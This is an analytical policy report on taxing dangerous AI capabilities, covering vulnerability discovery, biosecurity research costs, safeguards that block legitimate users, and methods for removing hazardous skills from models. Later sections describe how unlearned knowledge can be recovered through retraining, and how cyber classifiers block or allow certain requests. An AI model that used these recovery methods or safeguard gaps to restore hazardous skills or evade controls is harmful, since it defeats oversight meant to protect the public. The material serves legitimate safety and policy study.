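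Some of the checking has also moved to project maintainers, who have the least time for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched a service in October that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to sort the results.

Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He may be right, but the number would also be low if patches had arrived before attackers could exploit the flaws.

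Nearly a quarter of the ledger's entries are labeled "duplicate". Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings, but others are flaws that somebody else found first, so a tax on Mythos wouldn't have left them open. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, defenders who lost Mythos to a tax could switch to another model and lose little, but so could attackers.

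Companies that own their code have a much better record of fixing vulnerabilities than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product, Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can order its own engineers to fix its code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. By late November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That figure comes from the company, and "issue" could include many minor problems.

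Whether models that are better at finding flaws lead to more patches depends on who maintains the software. They do at a company with engineers to spare, but in open source, models find flaws faster than people can check and fix them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and the price of a patch

Anthropic's reports do not give the cost of a patch, but DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge comes closer to doing so. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes how teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted the flaws so they could score the results.

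In the AIxCC final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total planted as 70, while *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H, gives 63 challenges. The systems therefore found between 77 and 86 percent. DARPA uses the 86 percent figure and compares it with 37 percent at the semifinal a year earlier.

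The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java programs. They produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java.

The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $152 per successful task. A successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, or an assessment of someone else's report. Dividing the total by the 54 patches for planted and real flaws gives about $6,600 per patch, which is probably too high because several teams may have paid to fix the same flaw. Neither figure includes the time maintainers spend reading patches and deciding whether to accept them.

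Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 bill, and ordinary computing accounted for the rest. A use tax that doubled the price of every model call would therefore have raised the total by 23 percent, from $152 to about $187 per successful task, a small increase for a company that pays security engineers.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists prize money for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The government was therefore willing to pay an average of $10,000 per flaw, though the work itself may have cost more or less.

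The finalists' tools are open source, and their makers present them as a cheaper alternative to products like Mythos. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second, said a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get little useful information. Brunson has a competing tool to promote, but if bills that size already deter some small water companies, a tax would deter more.

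Price isn't the only obstacle, though, and removing a tax wouldn't help firms held back by the others. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed vulnerability-hunting agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, said some firms didn't see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Red tape had been the biggest obstacle.

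### Does a fixing bottleneck make the tax cheaper?

If maintainers can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, a tax that makes finding new ones more expensive may do less harm than it seems. For example, a maintainer might receive 100 valid reports a month and be able to fix 20. If a tax raises the price of scanning and the reports fall to 70, the maintainer still fixes 20, so nobody is less safe, provided the 30 missing reports weren't the most serious.

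Open-source defenders have to wait for volunteers to review the flaws they find, and that review is what limits them. An attacker needs only one flaw and no review, so finding it is the limiting step. A tax on finding flaws would therefore slow attackers more than open-source defenders, which is a good argument for the tax.

In the earlier cybersecurity example, outsiders lost $2 of protection for each use that a defender gave up, and the best tax was $0.70 a use. If those uses would only have made a queue longer, outsiders lose nothing and the best tax rises to $1.50.

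But there are good reasons to doubt that the $2 falls to zero. Mozilla and customers of Claude Security turned findings into patches quickly, so a tax on their scans would leave real vulnerabilities unpatched. Backlogs may also be temporary, since projects can recruit help. And a maintainer who learns of a critical flaw can put it ahead of 20 trivial ones, so a longer list of findings can be worth having even if most of them never get fixed.

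The bigger doubt is that the skill of finding flaws is also used to write patches. The contest systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and DARPA saw evidence that finding a flaw helped a system to repair it where other methods struggled. A charge on this skill could therefore also reduce the supply of fixes, which open source is short of. If each use that defenders gave up cost outsiders more than $3.75 in lost protection, the best policy in the example would be a subsidy. The next section considers whether a developer could keep the repair skill and drop the rest, which depends on how models learn.

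Time pressure makes fixing flaws more valuable. EconoTimes reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws before it publishes the details. If they take longer, their users will be exposed to anyone who reads the announcement.

### Medicine and biodefense

Some of AI's medical benefit comes through cybersecurity. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices, and its engineer Michael Brown told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many vulnerabilities. He didn't give a number, and he was describing his own company's work. The team had to build a new system because the devices run on compiled binary code, which AI models read much less well than the source code that programmers write.

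Vaccines, diagnostics and drugs are harder to count than software patches. A maintainer can accept a patch within weeks, and anyone can check that the flaw is gone. A drug candidate has to work in a dish, then in animals, then in several rounds of human trials, and most candidates fail. A model released in 2026 is very unlikely to have helped produce an approved medicine by the end of that year.

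When a developer reports that its model designed a promising antibody or saved a laboratory months of work, it is describing an early step. A laboratory with no stake in the model would still need to show that the molecule does what the model predicted. Even then, the researchers might have found something as good without the taxed skill, perhaps a few weeks later and with an older tool. The benefit lost to a tax is only the difference between what researchers achieve with the skill and what they would have achieved without it.

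A capability tax would affect an even narrower range of work. Most drug design doesn't require knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, so taxing performance on a well-designed pathogen test would leave much of it unaffected. The work most exposed to the tax is the work closest to the danger, such as predicting how a virus might escape a vaccine. The amount of such work can't be estimated from the number of drugs in development.

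Economists can still learn something from what happened when governments made it harder to study dangerous pathogens by ordinary means.

### Pathogen research after 2001

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US tightened its rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that someone might use as weapons. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with select agents and required laboratories to keep detailed records of how they stored, moved and used them. At the same time, the government spent much more on research into these agents.

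In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared the published literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside this select-agent research community. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions, and divided the number of papers by the US research funding awarded.

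The field grew. More people published more papers after 2002, and the networks of collaborating institutions expanded. The researchers had expected work to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, and it didn't. But each paper cost far more than before. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, gives the rates, from which the cost of a paper follows:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper |
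|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000, rising to $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000, rising to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* | no change | no change | no change |

Authors also left the select-agent field and newcomers replaced them at a faster rate than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

The laws may not explain all of the fall in papers per dollar. The comparison with *Klebsiella* research rules out causes that made all microbiology more expensive, such as rising salaries, but not the surge in anthrax funding. If the number of anthrax papers rose while papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, funding must have grown more than fivefold. Any field that grows so fast will spend heavily on new buildings and inexperienced teams, and a grant can take years to produce a paper. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable reason to receive biodefense money,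 so it can't show how much a funding surge alone would lower papers per dollar.

Interviews suggest that the rules account for a good part of it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that researchers everywhere complained about the paperwork. Some said it had doubled the time their work took. Money for experiments went to cameras, guards and walls. Staff had to record the precise volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory.

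Restrictions also delayed research. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, got clearance for its highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010 a new colleague needed six to nine months just to begin training at the level below. Her team had also waited nine months for a German institute to send a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

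The effect on foreign collaboration is less clear than news reports suggested. Casman told Grant that work between American and foreign authors had suffered. In the paper, though, joint work on Ebola grew, and joint work on anthrax declined only in studies that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. This is surprising, because those studies were less dangerous. Researchers may have avoided anything connected with a regulated organism, including work the rules hardly affected.

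Papers per dollar is also a crude measure of protection. A single paper on a working vaccine is worth more than 50 minor ones, and the study couldn't account for that difference. *Pathogen Security* recounts a more serious worry, which Casadevall and Relman had raised, that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. The study shows that research continued at two to five times the price because a willing government paid the difference, but it doesn't settle whether that worry was justified.

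### When safeguards block the wrong people

Safeguards on AI models restrict research in a different way. A classifier that screens for requests about exploits or pathogens will block some people with good reasons to ask.

Anthropic evidently found that its safeguards were a problem for security work, because it set up a Cyber Verification Program, a trusted-access scheme that lets security professionals work without some of them. Its May progress report mentions the scheme but doesn't give figures for how often the safeguards had been stopping security professionals or biologists.

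The best measure of how much a safeguard hinders beneficial work is the share of specialists' legitimate requests that it blocks. The error rate across all requests can be low even when that share is high. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and its safeguards wrongly block 1,000 of them. The developer can truthfully report an error rate of 0.1 percent. But if biologists and security researchers with legitimate but sensitive questions send only 2,000 of the million requests, and all the errors fall on them, the safeguards block half of their requests.

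Even that figure would overstate the loss when a researcher rephrases the question and gets an answer a minute later. It would understate the loss when a researcher gives up on the model for a whole line of work, because the requests they no longer send don't appear in the developer's statistics.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners when the US government restricted both models. The export-control directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, cited national security. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees.

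The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities has few other ways to obey such an order at once. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationalities.

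On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The suspension had lasted just under three weeks.

Users' losses are hard to measure and may have been small. The models had been available for only a few days, so few people could have built anything important on them, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. Collabnix (2026), a post written from Bengaluru by the organiser of a community of more than 17,000 engineers, describes losing access overnight with no date for its return. The post is good evidence of disruption, but it doesn't estimate how much work was lost.

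For most customers, the loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model for about 19 days. Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, which may have delayed their discovery of some flaws from June to July. A suspension that lasted a year, or covered every model at that level, would give much better evidence of how much defensive work depends on the skill. This one mostly shows that a rule aimed at some users can remove a model from all of them.

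### Would it have been different with a tax?

A restriction forbids or delays use, and users cannot pay to get past it. Hensley couldn't pay to have her colleagues cleared in a month, nor could the engineers in Bengaluru pay to keep Fable 5. Under a tax on use, users who value the work enough pay the charge and continue, so the uses that disappear should be those that users value least.

A tax also wastes less than restrictions do. The cost of an anthrax paper rose from $59,000 to $333,000. A tax of about 470 percent would have raised it by the same amount, but the government would have collected about $274,000 per paper to spend on something else. Money that a laboratory spends on guards and forms is wasted unless they stop a theft. The laws probably didn't cause the whole increase, but the comparison holds for whatever part they did cause.

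This argument leaves out external benefits. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. Fixing it protected everyone who uses those devices, but a maintainer with no budget might not have paid for the scan.

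Maintainers don't currently have to pay for scans, since Anthropic scans open-source code at its own expense. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that the company committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August. A tax on every query would still apply to free use. If the tax added 25 percent to the price of use and Anthropic kept its budget fixed, the $35 million would buy only $28 million worth of scanning.

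If a government agency funds a public laboratory's research, it can raise the grant to cover the tax, and the money returns to the government. This protects the laboratory only if the agency does raise the grant. The government was spending heavily on anthrax and Ebola research when those laboratories' costs went up, but a university group that studies a neglected disease may not have similar support.

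All of this assumes a tax on use. Under a possession tax, the developer may drop an unprofitable skill for everyone, and then even a vaccine laboratory willing to pay ten times the old price could not buy it. The laboratory would lose access because of a rule about the danger from someone else, as American users of Fable 5 did under the June directive.

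## Can a developer remove the dangerous part of a skill and keep the rest?

A developer can remove part of a dangerous skill from a model, but in published experiments this has often removed some related useful knowledge too. A tax that rewards removal therefore also rewards some of that loss.

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it picks up facts and skills by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. Later it practises tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software rewards attempts that succeed. A developer can try to remove a dangerous skill by taking related documents out before pretraining, confining what the model learns from such documents to one part of the network and later deleting that part, leaving the subject out of the practice tasks, or altering the finished model.

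### Unlearning

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave researchers a common test for it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. The questions cover knowledge such as methods for reconstructing viruses, which is one step short of instructions for making weapons.

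A low score suggests that a model doesn't know enough to help much with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

The paper also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), or CUT in an early draft. As a model processes a passage, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which reflect what it knows about the subject. RMU changes these activations for hazardous text and tries to keep them the same for everything else.

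In the draft, the researchers gave the original model two prompts, "You are a novice at penetration testing" and the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". (Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission.) They subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get h, a direction that leads from expertise towards ignorance. They repeated this for other hazardous subjects, then retrained the model to make the following quantity small:

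L = average over hazardous text of ‖new − (old + c·h)‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖new − old‖²

Here "old" and "new" are the activations of the original and retrained models on the same text. The number c sets how far to push the model towards ignorance, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving ordinary knowledge.

The draft reports results for two open-weight models. Zephyr-7B, the smaller one, fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions, about what guessing would score. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Yi-34B lost about as much hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score fell further, from 72.9 to 69.0 percent.

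In Zephyr-7B, the damage was greatest in the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, and the model lost even introductory knowledge of those two subjects. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to protect those subjects, but found that the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on the closer texts could restore the knowledge they were trying to remove.

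"The WMDP Benchmark" didn't try to unlearn chemistry because the benefit might not outweigh the harm to general ability. It also warned that unlearning cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggested giving approved users the original model.

### Data filtering

Data filtering removes dangerous documents before a model learns from them. In August 2025, Anthropic researchers tried this with information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes how they trained a small model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They trained one model on the remaining documents and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

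Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so filtering reduced the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. At the chosen threshold, the researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. Stricter filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that there wasn't much to remove. Also, the science test used general chemistry and biology questions, so it may have missed losses in specialised virology, where unlearning did much of its damage.

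Of the classifiers the team tried for deciding what to filter, a large model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real documents, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is difficult to define in short instructions.

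*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the open-model research group EleutherAI, describes a filter that needs less computing. It first checks each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that rarely appear outside discussions of dangerous biology. About 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A classifier examines the rest. The filter processed more than 400 million documents with less than 1 percent extra computing.

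EleutherAI's classifier erred mostly by flagging harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter removed more than 8 percent of the training data. If the 44 percent figure held across the removed data, more than half of it was harmless, and much of that was probably ordinary biology.

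A taxed developer would have little reason to fix a filter that removes harmless documents along with hazardous ones. If the filter misses a hazardous document, the model's score and therefore its tax may rise, but if it removes a harmless one, the developer loses only any sales that depended on it.

### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Even a careful filter misses dangerous facts in documents about something else, and removing all those documents would cost the model a lot of useful knowledge. Shilov and Cloud's team, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tried to get around this by letting the model read everything but controlling where in the network it stored biology. They call the method Selective GradienT Masking. They tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia:

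1. They reserved a small part of every layer of the network for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they let training adjust only the reserved part.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. They trained on the remaining articles in the normal way, then set the reserved part to zero.

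The method depends on the reserved part of the model also learning the biology in articles without the biology label. Once that part has begun to specialise, unlabelled passages on the same subject mostly adjust it too. The researchers measured this in an earlier experiment by removing Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

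A test on Wikipedia compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. With the part deleted, the model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one.

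But even the weak filter, which left every article on medicine and chemistry in place, made the model worse at those subjects than it would have been without a filter. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, since biology helps a model understand medicine. Deleting the reserved part also slightly reduced the model's general knowledge, by about as much as cutting the training computation by 5 percent, whereas filtering slightly improved it because the saved computation went to training on other subjects.

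The main limitation is the size of the models. Shilov and colleagues point out that theirs were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured how well each model predicted text instead of what it could do. They also removed biology as a whole, which made up 3.7 percent of the training text. A vaccine laboratory would want a model that knew all of biology except a few dangerous parts, and to make one the developer would need labels that separate those parts from the rest. The method tolerates missing labels, but someone still has to decide which parts count as dangerous.

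Deleting the dangerous part of a skill from a trained model produces a second, reduced model. The developer could sell the reduced model to the public and give the full one to vetted researchers. For tax purposes, that would count as withholding the dangerous part. The deletion would count as removal only if the developer destroyed the full model.

### Leaving cybersecurity out of practice

The main real example is from cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. It described the model's cyber capabilities as less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to Glasswing partners.

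The reduction didn't obviously harm the rest of the model. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6 percent on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1 percent for Opus 4.6, and that it was much better at biomolecular reasoning. Claude Security customers also used it for patching, so it kept some useful defensive skill, though they might have patched more with an unreduced version.

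Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a simpler method for the next two Opus models, saying that the company "intentionally avoided training" Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. This removes practice but not necessarily knowledge, because a model can still learn about security from pretraining data and is still trained on ordinary programming.

Opus 5, released on 24 July, got much better at cyber tasks anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, its strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off:

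| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

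In OSS-Fuzz, the model starts from an entry point into an open-source program and has to find a flaw without hints, then show how much control the flaw gives an attacker. The test covers about 830 entry points. In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that an earlier model found and has to write an exploit that can steal a secret file. In ExploitBench, it has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages.

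Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Of the four tests, OSS-Fuzz best supports this conclusion, because it is the only one built around finding unknown flaws. The Firefox test gives the model the crashes, so the 87.2 percent score is mainly evidence of skill at understanding flaws and starting to exploit them.

### Did leaving out the tasks cause the gap?

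It would help the case for a capability tax if leaving out cyber practice had removed exploitation skill and spared the rest. Opus 5 doesn't seem to be weaker than Mythos 5 overall. It scored 162.1 against 161.3 on Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The two models are far apart on exploits despite being about equal in general, which is some evidence that specialised training matters.

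But a proper test would compare Opus 5 with a copy that differed only in having practised cyber tasks. Mythos 5 is a different model, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Building an exploit usually takes much longer than noticing a flaw, and Opus 5 has trouble with long projects. In biology, where Anthropic's announcement mentions no similar omission, Opus 5 also matches Mythos 5 on short tests and falls behind on longer research. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per task.

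Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both Opus 4.8 and the earlier Opus model, yet the share of Firefox attempts that produced a working exploit rose from 8.8 percent to 52.4 percent, and full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes this to general improvement. So leaving a subject out of training may keep a model behind one trained on it, but it doesn't stop the skill from improving. A developer that wanted the same tax bill every year would have to remove more from each new model, which could eventually mean limiting its ability to program.

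The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 than Anthropic did. It tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. No model has fully broken through a second network, which has some basic protections. Opus 5 got as far as step 22 of 23 there, one step further than Mythos 5, but completed fewer steps on average.

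These networks had weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them. Writing new exploits may therefore matter less there than in Anthropic's tests. If many real attacks are similar, a model can lose much of its skill at exploiting new flaws and still be dangerous.

### What defenders keep and what they lose

Most programmers who look for flaws want to fix their own code, and Opus 5 seems to have kept most of the skill they need. In one of Anthropic's examples, it found the cause of a bug in a popular open-source package manager and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. This is an anecdote from the company that sells the model, but it is consistent with the OSS-Fuzz scores.

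Opus 5, which is weaker at exploitation, also has looser safeguards. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the cyber classifier on Fable 5, the public Mythos-class model, covers offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and finding flaws, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers on Opus 5 let anyone look for flaws in source code but still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

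Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5. Most programmers may gain more from fewer interventions than they lose from the model's reduced exploitation skill.

Some of the 85 percent comes from the decision to allow searches of source code. Anthropic could in principle make the same decision for a stronger model. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This works well for a bank's private software, but everyone has the code for open-source software, so attackers can search it too. And some defenders, such as engineers who look for flaws in medical devices, have only the compiled program.

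Losing exploitation skill is a bigger problem for defenders who have to confirm and rank flaws. A maintainer who can't fix everything needs to know which flaws an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence. A model that can find flaws but often can't exploit them adds to the maintainer's backlog and is less help in prioritizing it.

A failed exploit is also less informative when it comes from a weaker model. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 failed to produce a working exploit in 47.6 percent of attempts, compared with 11.6 percent for Mythos 5. A security team that took failure as a sign that a flaw was minor would probably make more mistakes with Opus 5. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can lift the blocks for vetted defenders, but they would still need Mythos 5 for skills that Opus 5 never learned.

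So partial removal in cybersecurity looks like a reasonable trade for ordinary programmers and a worse one for specialists. Whether a tax would encourage it depends on which test the legislature chooses. If the tax charged $1 million per percentage point and used the share of OSS-Fuzz targets where the model found a flaw, it would come to $80 million for Mythos 5 and $79.4 million for Opus 5. Leaving out cyber tasks would then have saved at most $600,000. If it used working exploits in Firefox instead, it would come to $88.4 million for Mythos 5 and $52.4 million for Opus 5, a difference of $36 million.

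A tax on finding flaws would therefore give a developer almost no credit for a model like Opus 5. The developer could lower its bill only by making the model worse at the part of the skill programmers use most. A tax on exploitation would fit better, but it would charge nothing for the help that a model good at finding flaws gives attackers who can write their own exploits.

### Does biology divide as well?

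In biology, removal is most likely to work when the danger comes from particular facts, such as a protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible. These facts appear in a limited number of documents, which a developer can filter out of the training data. Filtering is less suited to cybersecurity, because much of the skill consists of reading code carefully, and no developer could sell a programming model trained without code.

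An accurate filter would do little harm outside defensive work on the same pathogens, but someone has to decide what counts as dangerous, and that category can easily include useful knowledge. WMDP's biology questions, for example, cover viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the value of vectors in gene therapy, but included them because they judged that giving the general public this knowledge would bring little benefit and might do harm. A developer taxed on its model's WMDP score would have a reason to remove knowledge that gene therapists need.

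When the danger comes from general skill at biological reasoning, no clear line separates defence from attack. On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged about 0.22. The two models also performed comparably on a test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 more dangerous because it is better at long, open-ended research.

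One of its reasons is a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to its near-identical relative GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after giving up on telling the two targets apart, and nothing in the other.

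Three runs are too few to establish much. If the difference is real, though, it is between short and long tasks, and long projects are no more typical of attackers than of drug companies. A company designing a treatment for a muscle disease would want the same persistence that Anthropic worries about in a weapons programme, so removing that persistence would make the model less useful to both.

Tests for dangerous skills can also measure beneficial ones. Anthropic looks for early signs that a model could help design new biological weapons. For one of its tests, Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished variants of a harmless virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA, and the model has to predict which variants will assemble into a working shell. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on this test. If a tax used that score, a developer could lower its bill by making the model worse at designing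 gene therapies.

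## Does a removed capability stay removed?

A removed capability often doesn't stay removed. Researchers have recovered most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove from a model, in one case with 60 training examples. Models that never learned the material have usually resisted such retraining for longer, but they can still use the material when someone supplies it in a prompt.

"Removed" can mean that a model no longer shows a skill, that it no longer contains the skill, or that nobody can easily restore it. A model may fail every question about a virus while its parameters still contain the answers. Even a model with no information about the virus may be able to learn it in an afternoon of training.

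Under a tax on test scores, a developer pays less for a lower score whether or not the capability is easy to restore. In the earlier example, the developer would keep the $60 million it saved by cutting a pathogen score from 20 to 5 even if a stranger could raise the score back to 20 for $100. The hazard depends on the cost of restoring the skill, because someone who wants it will compare that cost with the cost of getting it elsewhere.

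Test scores can also misrepresent what a model knows. EleutherAI found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in models that act as agents, identifies a related weakness. Methods that alter a model's parameters rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

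### Hidden or gone?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer (1948), the parameters should look no different, apart from chance variation in training, from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it. In symbols:

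I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's parameters and U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If it is zero, no method can work out the answer from the parameters.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They collected facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157 questions. Because the 628 answers don't reveal the other 157, retraining would barely improve the model's test score if it had lost the facts, but the model might start answering again if it had only learned not to state them.

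After unlearning and retraining, Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the model without unlearning reached after the same retraining. This held for three sets of facts from its original training and three unlearning methods. Part of that ratio comes from guessing. If the model without unlearning scores 70 percent on four-option questions, guessing alone gives a ratio of 36 percent, and a ratio of 88 percent means that about four-fifths of the accuracy above guessing came back.

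Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test, Deeb and Roger increased its strength until the model's accuracy fell to 25 percent on questions it was still meant to answer correctly, and retraining still recovered most of the unlearned facts.

Made-up birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training, were an exception. Two of the three methods seem to have removed most of them. This matters for audits because a developer that tests its method on newly taught facts may get a far better result than it would on knowledge from the original training.

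In another 2024 audit, Łucki and colleagues restored a model's score without changing its parameters. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. A tax office that measured the model just after unlearning would have given a large tax reduction even though the model still had all of the knowledge.

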